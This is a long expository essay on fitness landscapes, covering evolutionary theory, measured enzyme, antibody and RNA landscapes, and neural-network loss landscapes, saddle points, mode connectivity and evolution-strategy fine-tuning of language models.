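Wright assumed that selection would carry a species to a peak, and worried about how it could then leave. Kaznatcheev questions that assumption. If climbs can take longer than the environment stays the same, a species may never reach a peak and could keep improving for as long as it exists. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares a landscape with such long climbs to a mountain that has become a maze.

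In Kaznatcheev's model, search is hard because of the number of steps it takes. A genotype with N genes has only N neighbours, so if there is a fitter one it is easy to find. Telescopic Turnip's blog post *The computational complexity of progress* extends the idea to technology, but wrongly attributes the difficulty to the share of helpful mutations becoming vanishingly small as the number of dimensions grows.

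Kaznatcheev sees three possible responses for biologists. They could abandon fitness landscapes, or they could restrict the model to landscapes with peaks that populations can reach quickly, provided they can show that real landscapes are like that. The third response, which he prefers, is to accept that organisms are often far from any peak. He also suggests saying that organisms are "adapting to" their surroundings instead of "adapted for" them, which would make evolution sound less like a process with a destination.

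Kaznatcheev's main evidence is a long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*, in which fitness was still rising after more than 50,000 generations in a constant environment. This fits his theory but is weak evidence for it, because bacteria on a landscape with no sign epistasis could also keep improving for that long if thousands of small improvements were available. By one estimate he cites, as few as 100 beneficial mutations had spread through the population in the first 20,000 generations. He also accepts that the bacteria might have crossed small valleys from one easily reached peak to another.

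In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) calculated how long a population takes to find gene sequences with a new function. They found that on many landscapes this time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if selection favours the right direction over a broad region.

### Worst cases and typical ones

A proof that some landscapes are hard does not show that most are. On random NK landscapes with a large K, climbs are very short. The exponentially long climbs occur on landscapes that mathematicians carefully constructed, in some cases only from particular starting points. Kaznatcheev studied worst cases because he saw no good reason to assume that real gene interactions resemble random numbers.

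The simplex method, a standard tool for planning production and transport, is usually fast in practice but can be very slow in the worst case. It climbs from corner to corner of a many-sided shape. Victor Klee and George Minty devised an example to show how slow it could be, and the landscape with the long climb through every genotype comes from that example.

Srivastava and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about nature from the hard landscapes. The models leave out much of real evolution, and nobody knows whether such landscapes are common in biology or even exist there. Measuring small landscapes cannot settle that question, because they have too few genotypes for very long climbs. Ten genes with two variants each give only 1,024 genotypes, so no climb can take more than 1,023 steps.

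## What measured biological landscapes show about getting stuck

For most of the twentieth century, biologists argued about rugged fitness landscapes but could not measure large ones. Experiments can now measure the fitness of hundreds of thousands of genotypes at once. Several of the landscapes measured this way have many peaks, yet most populations simulated on them reach a high peak just by climbing.

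### How to measure a landscape

Researchers choose a few positions in a gene and make a version of the gene for every combination of variants at those positions. They put the versions into bacteria or yeast, one per cell, and let all the cells grow together. They sequence the DNA before and after to measure how common each version is. Suppose one version is in 10 of every million cells at the start and 40 at the end, while the original gene's share stays the same. Cells with that version have grown faster than cells with the original, and the difference in growth rate gives the version's height on the landscape.

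The set of measured genotypes has to be complete, or nearly so, because a missing genotype can hide an uphill path or make its neighbour look like a peak. Most earlier experiments made random changes to an existing gene, which gave plenty of data on variants close to that gene and very little on those further away.

### An enzyme under an antibiotic

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, mapped part of the *E. coli* gene for an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They varied nine consecutive DNA positions, which determine three of the enzyme's amino acids. With four letters to choose from at each position, there are 4⁹, or 262,144, variants, and each has 27 neighbours that differ from it at one position.

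Most of these variants ruin the enzyme, which bacteria need, so the researchers gave the cells a spare gene to keep them alive and switched it off before the test. They then grew six parallel cultures in trimethoprim for 14 hours and obtained a fitness value for 99.7% of the variants. On their scale the original gene scores 0, and a score of 1 means a growth rate about 2.7 times the original's.

The enzyme did not work in 93% of the variants. Papkou and colleagues analysed a landscape of 135,178 connected genotypes, which include nearly all the working variants and many non-working ones next to them. This landscape has 514 peaks, about as many as one with completely random heights would have.

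| Peaks | Number | Fitness | Genotypes with an uphill path to a typical peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 408 | Below the original gene | 0.02% |
| Intermediate | 32 | Between 0 and 1 | 5.7% |
| High | 74 | 0.87 or more | 69% |

The researchers then simulated a million adaptive walks from random genotypes, and 76.5% of them ended on one of the 74 high peaks, after 5.6 steps on average. Bacteria on these peaks can withstand at least 100 times as much trimethoprim as the original strain. In a more detailed simulation, which followed individual bacteria in 2,600 populations, the figure was 73.1%.

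About a quarter of populations still got stuck lower down. A population counted as successful if it reached any of 74 peaks, which is easier than finding the single best genotype. Walks from the same starting point ended on about 30 different high peaks on average, so a biologist could predict that a population would probably become resistant, but not which genotype it would reach.

### Why so few populations got stuck

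Many paths lead to the high peaks. Two genotypes that differ at all nine positions have 9!, or 362,880, shortest paths between them, one for each order of the nine changes. Only about 1% of such paths to a high peak go uphill all the way, but that is still about 3,600 paths. The average genotype had about 1,200 shortest uphill paths to high peaks and only two to low ones.

The working variants are also close together. Going by Papkou and colleagues' counts, each has on average about 18 working neighbours out of 27, compared with about two if the working variants were scattered at random. Most working variants have one of two chemically similar amino acids in the middle position, and a single DNA change can turn one into the other. All the high peaks have one of these two amino acids, so a population that acquires either is usually on its way to a high peak.

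The number of peaks was therefore a poor guide to the risk of getting stuck. This landscape has as many peaks as a random one, but it has structure that a climbing population can follow.

### How many of the peaks are real

Measurement error can produce false peaks. On a flat landscape where every genotype has 27 neighbours, random error alone would make one genotype in 28 look like a peak. Simulations confirm that error makes landscapes appear more rugged than they are.

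Baheti, Raj and Saini (2025), in *Variations and predictability of epistasis on an intragenic fitness landscape*, reanalysed the enzyme data to see whether two mutations interact in the same way regardless of the rest of the genotype. They found that they usually do not. For one pair, the joint effect was better than the sum of the separate effects in 26% of high-fitness genotypes, worse in 34% and about equal in 32%. Changing one more DNA letter altered the type of interaction more than half the time. They called this dependence on the genotype "fluid" epistasis.

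In their published reports, reviewers for the journal eLife thought much of this could be an artefact. The analysis counted any deviation above 0.05 as an interaction, so a pair of mutations that scored 0.06 in one genotype and 0.04 in another seemed to interact only in the first, although error could easily explain the difference. One reviewer also pointed out that fitness has a floor. If each of two mutations ruins the enzyme on its own, having both is no worse than having one, so the floor alone can make them appear to interact.

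The revised paper, *Fluidity and Predictability of Epistasis on an Intragenic Fitness Landscape*, averages the six cultures and allows for the differences among them. Interactions among working variants still change often, but some of the changes among non-working ones were noise. The number of peaks fell from 514 to 127, and all 127 are in the working part of the landscape. One reviewer still found the paper insufficiently rigorous and its statistics not explained in enough detail to follow.

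Baheti and colleagues say that the original study relied on a single run, but Papkou and colleagues describe six. The two peak counts differ at least partly because the revised paper calls a genotype a peak only if it is significantly fitter than every neighbour. This test removes false peaks but can also miss real ones that are only slightly higher than a neighbour, so the count of 127 may be too low.

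The lower peak count makes the original result less surprising, because false peaks cannot trap an evolving population, but it does not overturn the result. Papkou and colleagues had already treated fitness differences below 5% as zero and found that the high peaks were still reachable, though by longer walks. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR* reports the same combination of ruggedness and navigability in another bacterial system and tests how noise affects the result.

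### An antibody with one influential mutation

*Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* (Schulz, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured a smaller landscape for an antibody against the virus that causes COVID-19. The researchers chose ten positions that often mutate in patients' antibodies and made all 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. Yeast cells displayed the antibodies on their surfaces with a fluorescent tag. Antibodies that fold stably appear there in larger numbers and make the cell brighter, so the researchers sorted the cells by brightness. The heights therefore measure stability instead of reproduction.

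One mutation, at position 53, changes the effects of nearly all the others. Schulz and colleagues compared the half of the landscape with this mutation to the half without it. The half with the mutation has more peaks but is much easier to climb. Nearly all its genotypes have an uphill path to the top, and uphill walks from about half of them reach it more often than not. In the other half, very few genotypes have an uphill path to the top.

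Schulz and colleagues tested whether the number of peaks could explain this by building 50 artificial landscapes with the NK model. Each had the same number of peaks as the antibody landscape and the same distance from the starting genotype to the top. Populations never succeeded on about half of them, and very few were as easy as the real one, so the arrangement of the peaks evidently matters more than their number. However, the antibody's peaks depend on a fitted model in which the researchers treated any interaction among more than three positions as noise.

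### A way round a valley

Extra dimensions can give a trapped population an indirect route to higher fitness. In the first three-gene landscape, a population at 100 is stuck, because every path to 111 begins with a loss of fitness. Suppose the organism has a fourth gene, and the eight original genotypes keep their fitness as long as this gene has its old variant, 0.

| Step | Direct path | Fitness | Detour | Fitness |
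|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1000 | 1.2 | 1000 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1100 | 0.8 | 1001 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1110 | 2.0 | 1101 | 1.3 |
| 3 | | | 1111 | 1.9 |
| 4 | | | 1110 | 2.0 |

The detour changes the fourth gene at the start and changes it back at the end, and fitness never falls. The first step leaves fitness unchanged, so selection does not favour it, but a population can drift to 1001 by chance. If 1001 had a fitness of 1.25, selection alone could take the population along the detour.

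Each additional gene may provide a detour. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others, 20 extra genes will provide at least one detour about 88% of the time. But extra genes also create new peaks, so adding them does not guarantee that a population will reach the highest one.

Such detours mattered little in the enzyme experiment, although biologists often give them as the reason rugged landscapes are navigable. Most populations could take an almost direct route to a high peak. The shortest uphill path from a genotype to a high peak averaged 6.65 steps, compared with 6.06 for the shortest path of any kind.

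### Equivalent genotypes and new forms

Neutral changes are common because many genotypes produce the same phenotype, such as the same folded shape of a molecule. A genotype–phenotype map shows which phenotype each genotype produces. Genotypes that share a phenotype and are connected by single mutations make up a neutral network, and a population can drift through one without losing fitness. In the detour above, 1000 and 1001 could be a neutral network. Together they have six other neighbours, while 1000 alone has three besides 1001.

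Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, worked out how these networks affect the number of peaks. They give each form a random fitness and treat each network as a single place on the landscape. If a network borders *n* other forms, it is a peak only if its own form is the fittest of the *n* + 1, so

probability that a network is a peak = 1/(n + 1)

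The expected number of peaks is the sum of these probabilities over all networks. The expected share of genotypes on peaks is the sum of each network's probability times its size, divided by the total number of genotypes.

For example, a central network of 1,000 genotypes might border 19 small networks of five genotypes each, which don't border one another. Every network has a different form. The central network has a 1 in 20 chance of being a peak, and each small one has a 1 in 2 chance. The expected number of peaks is 1/20 + 19/2, or about 9.6, but on average only about 9% of genotypes are on a peak. If the central network had five genotypes and each of the others had 1,000, the expected number of peaks would be the same, but on average half of all genotypes would be on one.

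A network is a peak only if it is fitter than every form it borders, so peaks that border many forms also tend to be higher. If fitness values are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average height of a peak that borders n forms is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.95 for the large network and 0.67 for a small one. Large networks usually border many forms, so the worst traps, which are large, low peaks, are rare.

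Srivastava, Louis and Martin checked the formulas against simulations on nine maps, most of them models of how RNA and proteins fold or fit together, and found the predictions accurate. Two of the maps had networks of the same sizes, but the map whose networks bordered fewer forms was much more rugged. Neutral changes therefore make a landscape smoother only when they bring a population next to forms it could not reach before.

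The theory's main simplification is that it assigns fitness values at random. Neighbouring forms are often similar and probably have similar fitness, so real landscapes may be smoother than the formulas predict. A map whose networks border very few forms is unlikely to have uphill paths to the top, but the theory does not show that bordering many forms guarantees them.

### Ten ways for RNA to fold

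An RNA molecule folds when some of its letters pair up. In nature, A pairs with U, and G pairs with both C and U. In *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026) compared this rule with the nine other possible rules for a four-letter alphabet. For each rule, they predicted the shapes of all 16.8 million 12-letter sequences. They then assigned random fitness values to the shapes 200 times and ran 1,000 adaptive walks on each resulting landscape.

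Under the natural pairing rule and two others, an average of more than 80% of walks reached the fittest shape. Walks succeeded much less often under four other rules. Under the most permissive one, which lets any two different letters pair, only 20% of walks succeeded on some landscapes, though more than 90% did on others.

The differences between the rules fit the formula for neutral networks. Under most rules, the average network bordered more than 22 other shapes. Under two of the four worst rules, networks bordered only 10 to 14, and lower peaks covered more than 3% of all sequences, compared with less than 1% under most other rules. Across the ten rules, the success of the walks depended closely on the share of peak sequences that were on the highest peak.

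These walks had a large target, because the fittest shape accounted for about 3% of sequences on average, or roughly half a million of them. Walks succeeded less often when that shape was rare. Goldbach and colleagues used a simplified method to predict the shapes, because nobody has measured the folding energies for most of the unnatural rules. For natural RNA, their method agreed well with standard software on the common shapes but missed some rare ones.

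### What small landscapes leave out

The enzyme landscape covers nine of the roughly 480 DNA positions in the enzyme's gene. The whole gene has about 10²⁸⁹ possible sequences, too many to ever measure. In their first analysis, Baheti and colleagues found that the highest peak became harder to reach as they considered larger parts of the measured landscape. If that trend continues, results from nine positions make evolution look easier than it is.

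The choice of gene matters too. Papkou and colleagues chose a region because mutations there often produce resistance. They expect more uphill paths in genes that tolerate more changes, and fewer in genes whose amino acids depend more strongly on one another.

Li, Majic and Westmann (2026) warn in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* that laboratory tests often measure a stand-in for fitness, sometimes in a different species. A protein that works well in yeast might not help the animal it came from. Even a bacterium's growth over 14 hours in trimethoprim is only one part of its success.

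Simulated populations are also simplified. An adaptive walk treats a population as a single genotype that changes by one mutation at a time, in constant surroundings and without sex. It also assumes that harmful mutations never spread, which is reasonable only for very large populations. Servajean and Bitbol (2023) dropped this last assumption in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*. On many artificial landscapes and some measured ones, populations of intermediate size reached the highest first peaks on average. Over the long run, larger populations did better. In the enzyme landscape, population size made little difference.

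### Wright's theory in nature

If most populations can climb to a high peak, they have less need for the shifting balance process, in which small groups drift across valleys. Evidence that this process is important in nature was already weak. In a 1997 review, Coyne, Barton and Turelli found some support for its separate phases, but few cases in nature that it explained better than ordinary selection in a large population. They also thought the last phase, in which the new combination of genes spreads, would be hindered because the offspring of crosses between a group on a new peak and its neighbours fall into the valley between them.

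Wright's defenders can point to a 1991 experiment by Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight. They kept flour beetles in many small groups and let the most productive groups send out migrants. Productivity rose, so the last phase of Wright's process can work, but the experiment did not show that any group had first crossed a fitness valley.

More recently, Schulz and colleagues used the antibody landscape to simulate populations whose offspring could move only to nearby places, so new mutations spread slowly. These populations often settled on a lower peak before moving to the highest one, and many more of them reached it than populations that mixed freely. This supports Wright's belief that a divided population searches better, at least on one small landscape, but it doesn't show that species in the wild have done the same.

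### Objections to the picture

In his 1986 biography of Wright, the historian William Provine argued that the famous contour map made no sense. Genotypes are separate points, and no one had explained how to arrange thousands of gene combinations along two axes so that they formed a continuous surface. Wright replied in 1988 that he had meant the map as an aid to intuition and not as mathematics.

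The biologist Sergey Gavrilets objected that the intuition about getting stuck is wrong, because a drawing of a landscape leaves out the many directions that may lead around a valley. He proposed "holey" landscapes instead, in which genotypes that survive about equally well form a connected network, and genotypes that do not survive are holes in it.

Suppose each genotype is randomly either viable or not. If genotypes were arranged on a flat grid with four neighbours each, about 59% would have to be viable before they joined into a network that spans the grid. With many genes, a large network forms once a viable genotype has more than one viable neighbour on average. For 1,000 genes with two variants each, every genotype has 1,000 neighbours, so only about 0.1% of genotypes have to be viable.

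In a holey landscape, one species can also become two without crossing a valley. Two populations can drift around a hole in opposite directions, staying viable throughout. If they meet again, their offspring may inherit a combination of genes that lies in the hole. But populations can't improve by moving through a network of equally fit genotypes. Improvement requires some genotypes to be fitter than others, which again raises the question of whether populations get stuck on peaks.

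Heights also change with the environment, and biologists call such a changing landscape a fitness seascape. In the enzyme experiment, some of the genotypes on high peaks also resist a chemically modified version of trimethoprim and others do not, so populations that had been equally fit would evolve in different directions after a change of drug. Li and colleagues describe similar shifts with temperature and drug dose, and note that the same group of genotypes can be hard to climb through in one environment and easy in another.

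Other organisms change the heights too. In 1993 the biologist Michio Hori described fish in Lake Tanganyika that eat the scales of other fish. Some have mouths that twist to the left, and others to the right. Prey guard against the more common kind, so the rarer kind feeds better until it becomes common. Neither form has a fixed height, because as a population evolves towards one form, that form's height falls.

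Defenders of fitness landscapes reply that most of these objections apply to the drawing, while the model needs only a set of genotypes, a rule for which are neighbours, and a height for each. Papkou and colleagues counted peaks and paths among genotypes with 27 neighbours without needing a contour map. Gavrilets's holey landscapes fit the same definition, and a seascape changes it only by letting the heights depend on the environment as well as the genotype.

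This is a good answer to Provine and Gavrilets, and it works well for changes that do not depend on the population, such as a new drug. It works less well for the scale-eating fish, because the heights depend on how common each form is. Biologists usually study such cases with game theory instead.

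## Local optima in the training of neural networks

Neural networks have the largest landscapes that anyone searches in practice. A point on a network's loss landscape is one setting of all its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. The height of that point is the network's error, or loss, on the training data. Lower is better, so a search gets stuck at a local minimum, the bottom of a valley, instead of on a peak. A large language model's landscape has billions of dimensions, one for each parameter.

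Engineers train neural networks by starting from random parameters and moving downhill by gradient descent. On a hilly landscape with two dimensions, this would usually end in a nearby hollow, well above the lowest point. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued that the main obstacle in high dimensions is saddle points, which are flat points where the landscape rises in some directions and falls in others. They described a common belief that the main obstacle was instead an abundance of local minima much worse than the best one.

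### Saddle points

At a flat point, the slope is zero in every direction. The point is a local minimum if the loss curves upwards in every direction, and a saddle point if it curves upwards in some and downwards in others. A horse's saddle curves this way, rising towards the front and back and falling away at the sides.

One of Dauphin and colleagues' examples is the function 5x² − y², which has a saddle point where x and y are both 0. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 halves x at each step and makes y 10% larger. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0.01, the search moves towards the saddle point and nearly stops, and y takes 49 steps to pass 1. If y started at 0.0001, it would take 97 steps. A saddle point therefore rarely traps gradient descent, but it can delay training for so long that engineers mistake it for a minimum.

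### Why flat points are rarely minima

Suppose that at a flat point the loss is equally likely to curve up or down in each of N directions, independently of the others. The point is a minimum only if the loss curves up in all N directions, which has probability 2^(−N).

The directions are not independent, however, because moving in one can change the slope in another. The curvature at a point is therefore a grid of N × N numbers, which mathematicians reduce to N principal curvatures. At a minimum, these are all positive. If the numbers in the grid are random, the principal curvatures spread out like electric charges repelling one another along a line. For all of them to be positive, they would have to be squeezed together, which is very unlikely. In *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, Dean and Majumdar calculated that for large N the probability that all are positive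 falls roughly as e^(−0.2747N²).

That figure is too extreme for a random landscape. *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* (Bray and Dean, 2006) found that all the principal curvatures at a flat point can shift upwards together without being squeezed, which is much more likely than squeezing. As a result, about e^(−N) of all flat points are minima.

| Directions | Coin flips | Random curvatures | Random landscape |
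|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 22,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 10¹¹⁹³ | 1 in 10⁴³ |

(The last two columns use formulas for large N, so they are only rough for 10 directions.)

The rarity of minima doesn't by itself explain why training succeeds. Gradient descent moves away from saddle points and towards minima, so it can end at a minimum however rare they are. Even if minima are a tiny fraction of the flat points, there can still be many of them. *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields* (Azaïs and Delmas, 2025) shows that the expected number of flat points can rise or fall exponentially with the number of dimensions, depending on how quickly the volume of the region considered grows.

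In Bray and Dean's landscapes, nearly all flat points below a certain height are minima, while above that height most are saddle points. A minimum far above the others is therefore extremely rare, so a search that gets stuck will usually be at a low point already.

Dauphin and colleagues tested whether networks resemble these random landscapes. They trained small networks on handwritten digits and photographs, all shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, then used Newton's method to look for flat points near settings that the networks had passed through in training. For the digits, they also searched from random settings. Newton's method divides the slope in each direction by the curvature, so it goes to saddle points as readily as to minima. As the theory predicted, the loss curved downwards in a larger share of directions at flat points where it was higher.

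They then changed Newton's method to divide by the size of the curvature and ignore its sign. On 5x² − y², this doubles y at each step, so the search needs 7 steps instead of 49. They also tried the method on a network with seven hidden layers that compressed and reconstructed images of digits. Gradient descent had stalled at an error of 1.0. Starting from there, the new method reached 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69. The search could evidently get past the stall, but this doesn't show that a saddle point caused it, because a long, nearly level slope would have looked much the same.

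### Paths between trained networks

In 2018 two groups independently trained networks from different random starting points and found that the good solutions were often connected by paths along which the loss stayed low, rather than sitting in separate valleys. Researchers call this mode connectivity.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, first tried straight lines between pairs of networks that classify small photographs. For one design, the network halfway along the line got 90% of test images wrong, no better than guessing among the ten categories. They then replaced the line with two segments that met at a point, and moved that point by gradient descent to minimize the average loss along the path. With this single bend, the loss and the test error stayed almost constant along the path.

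Combining the predictions of the network at one end of the path with those of a network 40% of the way along worked as well as combining the two ends, so the networks along the path were not just rewritten versions of the same one.

In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018), Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues trained ten networks for each of many designs. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones, moved each intermediate network downhill at right angles to the chain, and added more wherever the loss rose between neighbours. The table shows some of their results. ResNets and DenseNets are deep networks with shortcuts between layers.

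| Network | Image categories | Loss at minima | Highest loss on path | Test error at minima | Highest test error on path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow layer | 10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-56 | 100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

The barriers are low compared with the loss of an untrained network, which is about 2.3 with ten categories and 4.6 with 100. Draxler and colleagues conclude that the barriers essentially vanish as networks get wider and deeper. ResNet-56 was an exception to this trend, with higher barriers than the shallower ResNet-44 on both tasks.

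Both groups had to train the two endpoint networks before they could look for a path between them. Their results show that good solutions are connected, but don't show that training from a random start will reach one.

Later work has found such paths in many more networks. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found multidimensional regions of low loss that join many trained networks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends this work to models that generate data and models that learn by comparing examples.

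Even a straight line can connect separately trained networks with little or no barrier if researchers first allow for symmetries. For example, swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's behaviour unchanged but moves it to a distant point on the landscape. According to *BUMP* (2026), the first demonstration needed a particular kind of normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline, though later work relaxed these conditions. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) allowed for more kinds of symmetry and found such paths between separately trained GPT-2 language models.

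### What surplus parameters do

Draxler and colleagues explain how extra neurons can open a path. Suppose a network uses two hidden neurons, A and B, to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Exchanging the roles of A and B gives an equally good network, but every gradual exchange passes through networks that make mistakes. With a spare neuron, C, the exchange can take place without any:

1. C copies B's incoming connections, and the output gradually switches from B to C.
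2. B, which no longer affects the output, changes until it does A's job, and the output switches from A to B.
3. A, now free, takes over B's old job from C, and C is spare again.

A network can switch from one neuron to an identical one without changing its output, because only the sum of the strengths of their connections to the output matters. If neurons B and C are identical, these strengths can go from 6 and 0 to 3 and 3, then to 0 and 6, and the result stays the same.

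This account of how barriers can disappear is convincing, but training won't necessarily find a solution just because the network has enough neurons to represent it. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) describes a small network designed so that it could fit a rapidly varying function. Training almost never found that fit, because networks that start from random parameters tend to stay close to smooth, simple functions.

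### Tuning language models by random changes

Gradient descent calculates the slope in every direction at once. Without that calculation, searching billions of dimensions looked hopeless until Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tuned whole language models with an evolution strategy. At each step, their program makes 30 copies of a model, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and tests the copies. It then changes the original by

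(α/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where α sets the size of the step, N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, and Zᵢ is the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the average. If three copies score 40, 50 and 60, their weights are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The model moves towards the noise in the best copy and away from the noise in the worst.

The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared the method with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

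| Model | Before tuning | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Earlier evolution strategies had used 10,000 or more randomly altered copies for networks with only a few million parameters. The obvious explanation for needing just 30 copies was that better models are common near a trained one, so a few randomly altered copies will include some of them.

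Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that this cannot be the whole explanation. Early in training, many copies beat the original, but later nearly all of them were worse, and the original still kept improving. This happened with language models on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, and with a 60,000-parameter network that read handwritten digits. A program that moved only to better copies would have stopped, as if at a local optimum.

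A large random change to a network affects its score through curvature, which lowers the score by an amount that depends little on the change's direction, and through slope, whose effect depends heavily on direction. Suppose the original network scores 50 and two copies are each given a large random change. Curvature lowers both scores by 10 points, while the slope adds 1 point to one copy and takes 1 from the other, so the copies score 41 and 39. Both are worse than the original, but the difference between them shows which direction is uphill. A change a hundredth as large in the better direction gains 0.01 points from the slope and loses only 0.001 to curvature, because the loss from curvature shrinks with the square of the distance.

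Averaging many copies also cancels much of their noise. Dailey and colleagues calculate that averaging N copies leaves the expected movement in the useful direction unchanged but divides the irrelevant movement by √N. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the model still moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit in the useful direction. Little of that movement harms performance, because the landscape is nearly flat in most of those directions. On Sudoku, the gain per step levelled off at around 30 copies.

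Training was slower when the changes were small enough that some copies beat the original. Tiny changes to the parameters make a model's score jump erratically, which hides the slope. The method therefore works by estimating a slope from distant points, so its success is weak evidence that random variation finds improvements by luck.

Evolutionary strategies can fine-tune a language model with fewer than thirty copies. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) reports that models improved with only two copies once the scores were no longer rescaled. With two copies, rescaling gives weights of 1 and −1 whenever the scores differ, however slightly.

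*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that plain evolution strategies become ineffective and unstable at the scale of large language models. This is hard to reconcile with the Countdown results, although the formula the paper analyses weights copies by their raw scores, which adds noise that subtracting the average score would remove. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports a firmer limit. Initial training without gradients needs large populations, so the search takes little compute only after a model has already learned a great deal.

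### Guessing near a trained model

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) used no repeated steps. They made thousands of randomly altered copies of a model, kept the best 50, and combined their answers by vote. In most tests this matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies with the same amount of training computation. Voting accounts for part of the success, since it also helps the other methods.

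Guessing failed on untrained models and on a 0.1-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, but worked much better from about 1.5 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, it raised one 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 86.7%. The gain included 19.0 percentage points from problems the model had already solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 from problems it had got wrong. Copies that improved most on one task often got worse at others. The gains also levelled off as the researchers added more guesses, so learning very different skills may still take a structured search.

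The effect also appears in a small network that predicts the next point on a curve. After the network was trained on several kinds of curve, some random changes to its weights made it better at continuing a straight line. No random change to an untrained network made it nearly as good. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so random changes didn't help. Training on varied data apparently brings a network's weights close to those of many networks that each specialize in a different task.

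Gan and Isola compare this to the Baldwin effect, the idea that evolution favours genomes from which an animal can quickly learn useful behaviour during its life. The comparison concerns where a search starts and doesn't explain how evolution or training reached that starting point.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) calls the abundance of improvements around trained models an open question. Its test of 300 random changes to each of 18 models found lasting improvements in 12 of them. On average, only a fifth of the 20 best-scoring changes still helped on new problems. The paper suggests that guessing works when the region of good settings is wide, but this nearly restates the finding.

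### What low training error leaves open

A search can reach a low training loss without producing a capable system. In Draxler and colleagues' experiments with 100 image categories, adding a third layer to a simple network cut its loss on the training images from 0.66 to 0.44 but raised its error on new images from 41.0% to 43.7%.

Minima with the same training loss can also differ in how well they generalise, and nobody has a reliable way to tell them apart by their shape. Many researchers think wide, flat minima generalise better than sharp ones, but a standard objection is that sharpness depends on how the parameters are scaled. If a network multiplies its input by a and then by b, the settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give identical outputs. But raising b by 0.1 increases the output by 10% in the first case and doubles it in the second. Any measure of flatness has to account for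 such rescaling before it can explain generalisation.

Reinforcement learning can still stall when success is rare, as it did on the smallest Qwen model. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being right, only 3% of 30-answer batches contain a right answer, and a method that rewards only right answers learns nothing from the rest. The evolution strategy did better on that model, but it failed on more than 85% of the puzzles.

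### Whether gradual paths exist everywhere

Not every domain has a practical gradual path to complex abilities, even though gradient descent has produced systems that play chess, predict the shapes of proteins and write programs, and natural selection produced eyes and brains. A password check that only accepts or rejects treats a nearly correct guess like any other wrong guess, so there is no slope to follow. Mathematicians have also built landscapes on which every uphill path from some starting point is impractically long.

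Good evidence supports the weaker claim that gradual improvement works in a wide range of useful domains. But engineers choose designs, data and scoring rules that make learning possible, and they abandon many that don't work. Even in successful training, the network doesn't improve at every step, because each step usually follows a slope estimated from a small sample of the data.

Training succeeds partly because the feedback is graded. A language model in its first stage of training gets a score for every word it predicts. If it raises the probability of the correct word from 1% to 2%, its loss on that word falls by one bit, although it would still almost always guess wrong. Training can therefore reward progress long before the model can complete a task. Surplus neurons can also open up low-loss paths, and earlier training can greatly reduce the compute that later tuning needs.

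None of this explains why data from so many domains produce landscapes that gradient descent can handle. Real data tends to be simple, which probably helps but isn't a proof. Draxler and colleagues point out that a proof is difficult because the landscape depends on the training data as well as the network, and nobody has a compact mathematical description of real images or sentences. Evolution's landscape is even less well known. Most simulated populations reached high peaks on the measured enzyme landscape, but that landscape covered only nine DNA positions, far too few to show how an eye could evolve.

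## Whether trained AI systems search when they solve problems

Gradient descent might produce a chess network that generates possible moves, works out where each one leads and picks the best. It might instead produce one that has learned from millions of positions which moves tend to work in each kind of position. Only the first performs an internal search, though both might play the same moves.

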